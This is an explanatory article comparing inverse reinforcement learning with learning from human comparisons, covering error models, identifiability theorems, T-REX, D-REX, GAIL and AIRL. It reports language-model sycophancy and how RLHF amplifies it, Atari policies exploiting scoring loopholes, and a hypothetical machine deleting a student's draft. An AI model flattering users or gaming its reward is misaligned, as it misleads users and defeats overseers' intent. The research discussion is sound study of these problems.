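Most robots are much harder to steer than an Atari game, where a joystick gives the player complete control. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues asked 15 people to teach a robot arm with seven joints to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. The participants steered the arm with a keyboard, and many struggled. Each person trained the robot twice, once by giving an IRL algorithm five demonstrations and once by giving a single demonstration followed by answers to 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that both methods would learn about equally well from a simulated person.

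In the test with real people, participants judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that method for future use. The robots trained by IRL often did not reach for the goal. In several cases the algorithm had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, and in one test layout the obstacle stood closer to the robot than it had during training. This is one of the few direct tests against IRL. However, the comparison method also started from a demonstration, and the researchers thought that better features and more varied training layouts would have helped IRL.

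Participants did not find the winning method significantly easier to use. The computer needed about 45 seconds to work out each new question, and several people complained about the wait. Palan and colleagues had also run simulations on three tasks, in which one computer-generated demonstration and 10 comparisons taught as much as 20, 30 and 35 comparisons alone. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons, close to the fifteen in Akrour's much simpler experiment. At 45 seconds each, those comparisons would take between 8 and 19 minutes to generate. But on the robot arm, where even the computer had trouble producing good demonstrations, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

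Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, measured effort more directly with a standard workload questionnaire. Twelve people corrected a robot arm by moving it with their hands, and another twelve compared simulated movements. Physical demand averaged 31.7 for the demonstrations and 3.8 for the comparisons. Overall workload was 24.2 for the demonstrations and 17.4 for the comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance. Without physical demand, the gap shrank to 22.7 against 20.1, so there was no clear reduction in mental effort.

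Sometimes a demonstration is easy to give but does not show what the person wants. This can happen with driving, Abbeel and Ng's example for IRL. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues recorded 15 students in a driving simulator and later invited them back as passengers. Each student rode in simulated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The students did not know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to make their own style harder to recognize.

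On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. In each of the four driving tasks, at least 80 percent preferred the style they believed was most like theirs, but 46 to 67 percent were wrong about which style that was. An IRL algorithm that learned perfectly from these drivers would produce a car that many of them would like less than a more defensive one. Asking them to compare rides would correct this, but collecting more demonstrations would not. The study was small, and the difference between own and preferred style was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks. Still, it gives a reason to prefer comparisons even if demonstrations were free.

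### When AI supplies the feedback

Developers can now also have a language model, rather than a person, compare two responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI comparison of two summaries cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The estimate excludes the cost of training the annotators and setting up the AI labelling. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, an AI evaluation cost about $0.05, a fifteenth of the human price.

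If only comparisons had become cheaper, this would have strengthened the case against demonstrations. But language models can write demonstrations as well. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, paid for both kinds of data from OpenAI's GPT-4o at February 2025 prices, and set these costs beside published estimates for human work:

| | Demonstration | Pairwise comparison | 10,000 demonstrations | 10,000 comparisons |
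|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written or judged by a person | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 | $5,000–10,000 | $6,700 |
| Written or judged by GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | $23 | $11 |

A short written demonstration from a human seems to cost about as much as a comparison, though this is a rough estimate because the prices come from different kinds of tasks. The gap was much larger for the backflip in the 2017 experiment. With AI feedback, a demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison, but the difference is $12 for 10,000 examples. At these prices, the choice between them depends almost entirely on how much a model learns from each example.

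To measure that, Raghavendra and colleagues trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters more than 1,000 times, on 100 to 20,000 examples. The tasks were summarization, helpful conversation, following instructions and school mathematics. They used the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning for text, and the comparisons mainly for direct preference optimization, which trains the model on preferences without a separate reward model.

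With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons worked better, often one with mostly comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples worked as well as 20,000 when demonstrations made up a quarter of the smaller set and three quarters of the larger. When the researchers varied the assumed prices, spending most of a larger budget on comparisons was usually still better, unless demonstrations were much cheaper.

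Comparisons without any demonstrations worked poorly, above all in mathematics, where the untrained model often gave an answer without showing its working. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations before using comparisons improved results on mathematical benchmarks by 15 to 20 percent. As in Montezuma's Revenge, the model needed examples of behaviour it rarely produced before comparisons could refine that behaviour. Demonstrations first and comparisons later was the best order, which Jeon's simulated learner also chose. But here, too, the model only copied the demonstrations, so the results do not show what IRL could have learned from them.

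AI judgments can also reduce the number of questions people must answer. In simulated tests, Merker and colleagues used a language model to guess which features of a scene were irrelevant to a robot's task, such as the robot's distance from an apple. Their program also detected which relevant features the demonstrator had neglected. It discarded what the demonstrations seemed to imply about those features and chose comparisons that would test them instead. After five comparisons, the resulting behaviour scored 13 percent higher than with a standard method of choosing questions.

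Cheap AI feedback is less helpful when the goal is to match one person's taste, because that person has to supply the evidence. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) describes a test in which one author wrote some demonstrations and also compared 500 pairs of a language model's responses. Training on those comparisons did not bring the model closer to the author's style, because all the responses were too far from it. Even when the model first learned to copy the demonstrations and then produced new pairs, it took more than 500 comparisons to match a method that learned from the demonstrations alone. The test covered only one person and one model, but writing a few demonstrations was far less work for that person than judging hundreds of pairs.

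## Imperfect demonstrators and the limit of imitation

Even with unlimited demonstrations, IRL would have trouble with people who make mistakes. An algorithm that looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal will treat the mistakes as intentional. Maximum-entropy IRL allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many demonstrations. But people also make systematic mistakes, which don't cancel out because further demonstrations repeat them.

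*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. An algorithm that models only random error cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias is no better. If the algorithm assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

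In a 2017 essay on misspecified models of people, Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on a made-up procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. The payoff shrinks slightly with each day of delay, so a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. When Alice was modeled as rational apart from random noise, the algorithm assigned a very high probability, after she had waited six days, to her not caring about the task. That probability never became high when the model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards too much weight.

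The model that best predicts a person's behaviour can be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts the right action 99 percent of the time. A model that includes the real goal could reach 100 percent, but a small error elsewhere in it would bring it below 99.

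### The easy goal inference problem

Two years before the comparison experiments, Paul Christiano asked whether the difficulty would disappear with unlimited data and computing power. He imagined a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task was to infer from it any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this problem the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out every practical obstacle, and argued that it was still far from solved.

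The table predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so a machine that follows it will do only as well as the person. To do better, the machine needs information about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In IRL, this information comes from the error model, which describes how people depart from the best action. Christiano therefore regarded the error model as the central part of the method, although researchers usually modelled the errors as simple random noise. He doubted that a realistic error model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

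The usual machine learning method of selecting the model that predicts best does not supply an error model either, because two models can predict exactly the same behaviour but classify different parts of it as mistakes. Christiano thought simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, and he considered goal inference a promising line of work. But he expected the approach to fail for tasks like designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions have wide consequences and nobody has a good account of their errors.

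### One action, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

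Suppose that a person has a choice of tea or coffee and takes tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Action | Best drink to bring this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

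The rewards in the second row are those in the first with the sign reversed. Watching the person take tea a hundred more times would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict it. Observing the person in new situations would not help either. If the person later takes juice over coffee, juice has a higher reward than coffee under the rational planner and a lower one under the anti-rational planner, while the indifferent planner just gets another entry in its list of actions.

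Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof needs only a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. A machine that makes no assumptions about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever policy it adopts, it would lose at least half as much as from the worst possible mistake under some reward function consistent with everything it has seen.

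The usual remedy when many explanations fit is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour, so the program for an explanation cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. All three explanations in the table are close to this minimum. The rational one needs only a few extra lines to assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest reward. The other two are just as easy to build. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite, since reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs.

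They also argued that an explanation people would endorse is probably more complex than these degenerate ones, though this is a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. What people consider irrational also varies between cultures and can change within one person. The result depends somewhat on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

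People do guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about rewards and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. They called these normative assumptions and thought a few might be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

### What unlimited data would reveal

A perfectly rational demonstrator also leaves the reward partly undetermined. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, changes neither the best behaviour nor the order of preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of data leaves open when there is an unlimited amount of it and the learner's model of the person is correct:

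| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A perfectly rational person's choice of actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A noisily rational person's choice of actions in every state | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keep its average the same |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything except their order and which of them are zero |
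| Comparisons of clips with Bradley–Terry errors | Only the rewards for events that cannot happen |

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number and γ is the discount factor. The agent gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. The additions cancel over a whole trajectory, except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so they never change which policy is best.

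The last two rows of the table show that comparisons with errors reveal more than comparisons without them, because the error rate indicates how far apart two options are. If a person picks A over B 73 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward difference of 1. Someone who never errs picks A every time, whether the difference is small or large. The size of the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 10. An even gamble between the best and the worst is worth 5 on average, so it beats the middle outcome. If the middle reward were 9 instead, the ranking would be the same but the gamble would be the wrong choice.

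Comparisons perform well in this analysis, but much of their advantage depends on the assumed error model. Skalse and colleagues point out that under many other kinds of error, comparisons would not reveal the size of a difference, and that the result requires people to judge each pair many times. They also found that most of the ambiguity does not matter if the only aim is to find a good policy in the same environment.

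The ambiguity can matter a great deal in a different environment, which is where IRL was supposed to have its advantage over copying. Suppose that an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for X and 1 for Y have the same average as rewards of 2 for X and 0 for Y, so no demonstration in this environment can distinguish them. In a new environment where the action always leads to Y, the first reward function values it at 1 and the second at 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that the learned reward can take any value wherever the effects of an action have changed. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors avoid this problem, because a person can compare a clip that ends in X with one that ends in Y. The problem arises only when the reward may depend on how an action turns out, and not just on the current state and the action.

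### Attempts to model the mistakes

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases along with their goals. They used simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters, one was a short-sighted planner, one was overconfident and underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and one was underconfident and overestimated it. Each also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all.

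A neural network stood in for the planner. The researchers trained it to imitate how a demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour, and then searched for the rewards under which it would reproduce the observed behaviour. They avoided the impossibility result by assuming that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids, and by adding one of two further assumptions. Either the program knew the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 grids, or it started from a planner trained to be nearly optimal. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

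| Treatment of mistakes | Average over the twelve demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assume there are none | 67.0 |
| Assume they are random | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a nearly optimal planner | 86.4 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that starting point | 2.6 |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. The last row shows how badly the method does without assuming that people are roughly rational, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

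Shah and colleagues were nevertheless discouraged, because the neural network was a poor planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for the network trained on known rewards. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning a demonstrator's biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning, because the exact planner did very badly with several of the noisy demonstrators and averaged only 71.9 percent over all twelve. The experiments used simple simulated worlds and no human demonstrations.

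Small mistakes in the error model may be unavoidable, and they can badly distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, two almost identical models of a person can lead to completely different inferred rewards. The proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

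More encouragingly, they also proved that, under one assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers that bound. The assumption is roughly that if increasing some part of the reward has made an action less attractive, increasing it further does not make the action more attractive again. Simple navigation problems can violate this assumption, but the simulated biases that Hong and colleagues tried behaved as the result predicts.

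Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed nearly optimal play incorrectly inferred where they were trying to land. As the researchers gradually replaced this assumption with a model of how the players behaved, the error shrank steadily. This supports work on better models of people, but the goal in the game was a single number that the researchers already knew. They also assumed that the data would identify one reward function if the model of the person were correct, which sets aside the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues described.

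### Learning from ranked failures

Ranking the demonstrations is another way to learn from flawed ones. Suppose three recordings show a robot running 10, 20 and 30 metres. A method that reproduces the average demonstration will aim for 20 metres. If somebody ranks the 30-metre run best and the 10-metre run worst, a learner can infer that running further is better and try to run further than in any of the recordings.

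*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, an algorithm based on this idea. T-REX takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best, cuts short clips from them, and trains a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss to score clips from better demonstrations higher. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward. The reward model is much like the one in the 2017 experiments, but all the comparisons exist before the policy starts training, so nobody has to supervise the policy's training.

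For each of eight Atari games, the team ranked 12 demonstrations from partly trained programs by their true scores. In all but one game, the team drew 6,000 pairs of clips from these demonstrations. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. It also did better than a form of behaviour cloning and an adversarial form of IRL in seven games. On simulated robots, it clearly outperformed the demonstrations for Half-Cheetah and Hopper but was less reliable for Ant.

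In these tests, somebody still had to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed this requirement with an algorithm called D-REX. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones. D-REX ranks the trajectories on the assumption that more randomness means worse performance, and passes them to T-REX. For the Atari games, ten demonstrations produced 100 ranked trajectories at five levels of randomness.

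| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

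D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of these seven games and in both robot tasks, by 77 percent on Hopper and 418 percent on Half-Cheetah. Both sets of results report the best of three training runs, so they look better than a typical run would. The Qbert scores are also poor evidence that the algorithms inferred the goal, because T-REX's policy found a repeatable way, absent from the demonstrations, to lure an enemy off the edge, and D-REX's policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

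One of T-REX's failures was in Pong, where it learned to prefer long games that neither side clearly won. This resembles the endless rallies in the 2017 experiment when all the comparisons were collected at the start. A ranking shows which recorded trajectories are better, but it doesn't guarantee that going further in the same direction would be better still. In the running example, a reward that peaks at 30 metres fits the ranking just as well as one that keeps rising.

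Rankings still remove much of the ambiguity in IRL. A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, but a single strict preference between two trajectories rules it out. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison excludes all the weights on one side of a plane. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues calculated that each random cut of this kind removes half of the remaining possibilities on average, so seven would remove about 99 percent. Real comparisons are not random cuts and often overlap, so they rule out less. Rankings also show the learner what to avoid, which a set of good demonstrations does not.

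T-REX also worked with less reliable rankings. On Hopper, it tolerated up to about 15 percent wrongly ordered pairs. For the Atari games, paid online workers ranked the demonstrations from videos, and their majority vote was correct for 63 to 88 percent of the pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Another test used recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores. The learned policies significantly outperformed the best human recording in Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

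These experiments are good evidence that comparative information can help a learner outperform its demonstrators. They are weaker evidence for collecting comparisons instead of demonstrations, because T-REX learns from demonstrations and its inventors call it IRL, while D-REX needs no human comparisons. D-REX does assume that the demonstrator does better than chance and that random actions make performance worse. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a mild one. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that performance may not fall steadily with added noise in more complex tasks, and that a policy trained on a fixed reward can reach states that the demonstrations never covered.

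### Raters who make the same mistakes

Learning from comparisons also assumes a model of human error. The Bradley–Terry model treats a rater's mistakes as random, and so did the extra allowance for error in the 2017 experiment. Neither accounts for raters who make the same mistake, like those who rewarded a robot hand for seeming to grasp an object. Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of random errors on the reward model but reinforces the errors that raters share.

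In language models, the most closely studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. It used 23 features of each pair of responses to predict which response people had chosen, with 71.3 percent accuracy. All else being equal, people tended to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs.

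Later work suggests that this bias is real but uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred responses in three collections of human comparisons were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Even a modest bias can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this happens. RLHF rewards high-scoring responses but penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, the reference model. In the ideal case, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(k·r), where r is its reward and k is the strength of the optimization.

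Training on comparisons can turn a slight preference among raters into near-constant behavior. Suppose a user states something false and the reference model agrees 20 percent of the time. Raters choose the agreeing response over the correcting one in 60 percent of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power k. The trained model agrees 27 percent of the time at k = 1, 65 percent at k = 5 and 94 percent at k = 10.

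To measure how often reward models favour sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues had public ones score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a deterioration in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

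Training on demonstrations can also make models sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open language models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning, which copies demonstrations, was already at least 92 percent of its level after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of flattering personal advice, fine-tuning raised the average sycophancy score from 47 to 78 percent, but it lowered the scores on a test of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and other training recipes may behave differently. Still, the results give little reason to expect that returning to demonstrations would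 cure sycophancy.

Comparisons solved the problem of demonstrators' limited ability, because people can often judge behaviour that they cannot perform. They also require a weaker assumption about human error, which covers one judgment rather than a long series of decisions. Researchers can check this assumption when they know the true score, as Ibarz and colleagues did for Atari.

With preference comparisons, the deeper part of the problem concerns the rater instead of the demonstrator. Choosing a clip is also an action, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. A rater who has the opposite preferences and always picks the clip they like less gives the same answers as a sensible rater. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out by assumption. That assumption is safe enough when one clip shows a robot falling over, but much less safe when the rater shares the user's misconception. Checking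 whether raters agree may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push many raters towards the same mistake.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim, set just high enough that training does not make the model more sycophantic. This requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and a way to know which claims are false. The comparisons do not show which claims are false, just as Christiano's complete table of a person's behaviour did not show which actions were mistakes.

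## Why inverse methods were hard to scale

IRL was hard to use on large problems, even with perfect demonstrations. Each training step requires an estimate of how a policy would behave under the current reward, whereas a step of comparison learning requires only the two clips that a person compared. From 2016 onwards, researchers found ways to make this estimate with less computation, but the resulting methods were unstable and at first failed on Atari games.

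### The two gradients

Both kinds of training change the reward function's parameters in small steps along the gradient, the direction of change that most quickly raises the probability of the observed choices. ∇r(ξ) denotes the direction that most quickly raises the reward of a single trajectory ξ.

In maximum-entropy IRL, the log probability of a demonstration is its reward minus the logarithm of the partition function Z:

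log P(ξ demonstrated) = r(ξ) − log Z, where Z = Σ exp r(ξ′).

The derivative of log Z is the derivative of Z divided by Z, which comes to Σ [exp r(ξ′)/Z] ∇r(ξ′). The expression in brackets is the model's probability for trajectory ξ′, so the sum is a weighted average over all trajectories. Averaging over the demonstrations gives

gradient = (average of ∇r over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇r over the trajectories the model predicts).

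Training therefore raises the reward of what people did and lowers the reward of what the model predicted they would do. Averaging over the predicted behavior takes the most computation, because that behavior comes from a policy that maximizes the current reward plus a bonus for randomness. Finding that policy is a reinforcement learning problem, and every change to the reward creates a new one.

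The same steps work for a comparison, but the sum has only two terms. If P₁ is the predicted probability that the person prefers ξ₁, and the person does prefer it, the derivative is ∇r(ξ₁) − P₁∇r(ξ₁) − (1 − P₁)∇r(ξ₂). This simplifies to

gradient = (1 − P₁) [∇r(ξ₁) − ∇r(ξ₂)].

The factor 1 − P₁ is the probability that the reward model assigned to the wrong answer, so choices the model rated unlikely change the reward most. The formula depends only on two recorded clips. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, accordingly treats this step as binary classification, a standard form of supervised learning.

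If the learner in the earlier example currently gives trajectories A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When each reward can change separately and a person demonstrates B, the gradient is +0.76 for B, −0.67 for A and −0.09 for C. If the person instead prefers B to A, it is +0.73 for B, −0.73 for A and zero for C. Calculating the gradient from the demonstration requires the rewards of all three trajectories, but the comparison requires only those of A and B, so it would be no harder with a million trajectories.

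Early IRL programs calculated the full sum exactly by working through every state of the environment. This is practical only when there are few states and the program knows how actions change them. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared classic IRL to a standard optimization method called dual ascent, which sets weights, solves the whole problem with those weights, and then adjusts them. The method works well if each solution takes little computation, but in IRL the rewards are the weights and each solution requires a full run of reinforcement learning.

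### Estimating the sum from samples

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) avoided most of this work by estimating Z from a sample. The method runs the current policy and gives each resulting trajectory ξ a weight of exp(r(ξ))/q(ξ), where q(ξ) is the probability that the policy produces ξ. The average weight is an estimate of Z. Dividing by q keeps trajectories that the policy produces often from counting too much.

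The estimate is most accurate when the policy already behaves as the model predicts, but finding such a policy was the original problem. Finn and colleagues therefore improved the policy and the reward function together. They alternated between updating the policy slightly towards higher reward and updating the reward function slightly using all the trajectories collected so far. This way, they didn't have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem between reward updates.

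Estimates of this kind can be very erratic. In the three-trajectory example, Z is 11.11. Suppose the policy produces A only 1 percent of the time, B 50 percent and C 49 percent. Their weights are then 739, 5.4 and 2.0. About nine in ten samples of ten trajectories do not include A, and these give an estimate of around 3.8. When A appears once, the estimate jumps to about 77. The estimates average to the correct value over many samples, but hardly any single sample gives an estimate close to 11.11.

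A small sample can also omit the demonstrations. Training can then raise their reward indefinitely, because the estimate of Z does not rise with it. Finn and colleagues reported that this happened often and prevented it by adding demonstrations to the sample. They also penalized rewards that changed abruptly over time or failed to increase as a demonstration approached its goal.

They tested the method on a real robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations that people gave by moving its arm. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. The robot had cracked a plate when it used the team's own handwritten objective for this task. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup. The table compares the method's success rates with those of an earlier method, which also used samples but did not improve the policy that produced them.

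| Task | Earlier IRL method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

These were good results for 2016, but the last column undercuts the main argument for IRL, that a reward transfers better than a policy. In the harder task, the learned reward explained the demonstrations only near behaviour the policy had produced. Finn and colleagues suggested that in such cases one could keep the policy and discard the reward. They also tried to learn rewards directly from camera pixels, but found the problem too underdetermined to solve.

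### Turning the reward into a discriminator

Ho and Ermon questioned whether a learner needs a reward if its only aim is to imitate. They proved that running IRL and then reinforcement learning is equivalent to finding a policy that visits each state-action pair about as often as the expert does. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy to match these frequencies directly.

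GAIL is based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading way to generate realistic images. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces imitations, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real examples. In GAIL, the policy is the generator. The discriminator receives one state and one action at a time and estimates the probability that the pair came from the policy. The reward is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it rises as the probability falls.

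Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from programs trained on the true reward. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60 percent of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target. GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert. By mid-2016, imitation through a learned reward signal could therefore take about as much practice as one ordinary run of reinforcement learning, which learning from comparisons also requires.

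Later that year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is a kind of GAN. Since the program can calculate how likely the policy is to produce a trajectory, the discriminator only has to learn how likely the demonstrator is to produce it. In maximum-entropy IRL, that probability is exp(r(ξ))/Z, so training the discriminator trains the reward. Paul Christiano, a joint first author, was also first author of the comparison experiment seven months later, so he knew this line of work well. The 2016 paper described developing more stable and scalable algorithms as a major challenge for both GANs and IRL.

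Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried this out. With a discriminator that judged whole trajectories, the method failed on all but the simplest of four tasks, because the discriminator overfitted and gave the policy little useful guidance. Their own method, AIRL, judges a single state s and action a instead:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)].

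Here D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is a learned function. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The difference from GAIL is clearest at the end of training. Suppose that in some state the expert turns left 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent. The policy starts by choosing each half of the time and later copies the expert exactly. If both reach this state equally often and the discriminator is as good as possible, the values are:

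| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL reward at the start | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| AIRL reward at the start | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| GAIL reward at the end | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AIRL reward at the end | 0 | 0 |
| AIRL's f throughout | −0.22 | −1.61 |

Both methods initially reward turning left. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and each method's reward becomes the same for every action. GAIL's discriminator then contains no information about what the expert wanted, but AIRL still has f, the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action.

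This f is still a poor description of a goal because it measures how good each action is in the training environment. If turning left led to the exit of a maze during training, f still assigns a higher value to turning left after someone has blocked that path. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g(s), which depends only on the state, and a potential-shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), which can account for the effects of the training environment. They proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if actions have predictable effects, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect.

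They tested this on the four-legged Ant, again with computer-generated demonstrations. On the normal Ant, the expert scored 1,538, GAIL 1,359 and AIRL 1,239. They then shrank and disabled two of its legs. GAIL's old policy scored −59, while a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130 by turning round and crawling on the two remaining legs. Reinforcement learning on the true reward scored 316. This was the kind of transfer IRL was meant to provide, but limiting the reward to states lowered performance on Half-Cheetah with no change of body, from 1,840 with the unrestricted reward to 892.

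### AIRL on video games

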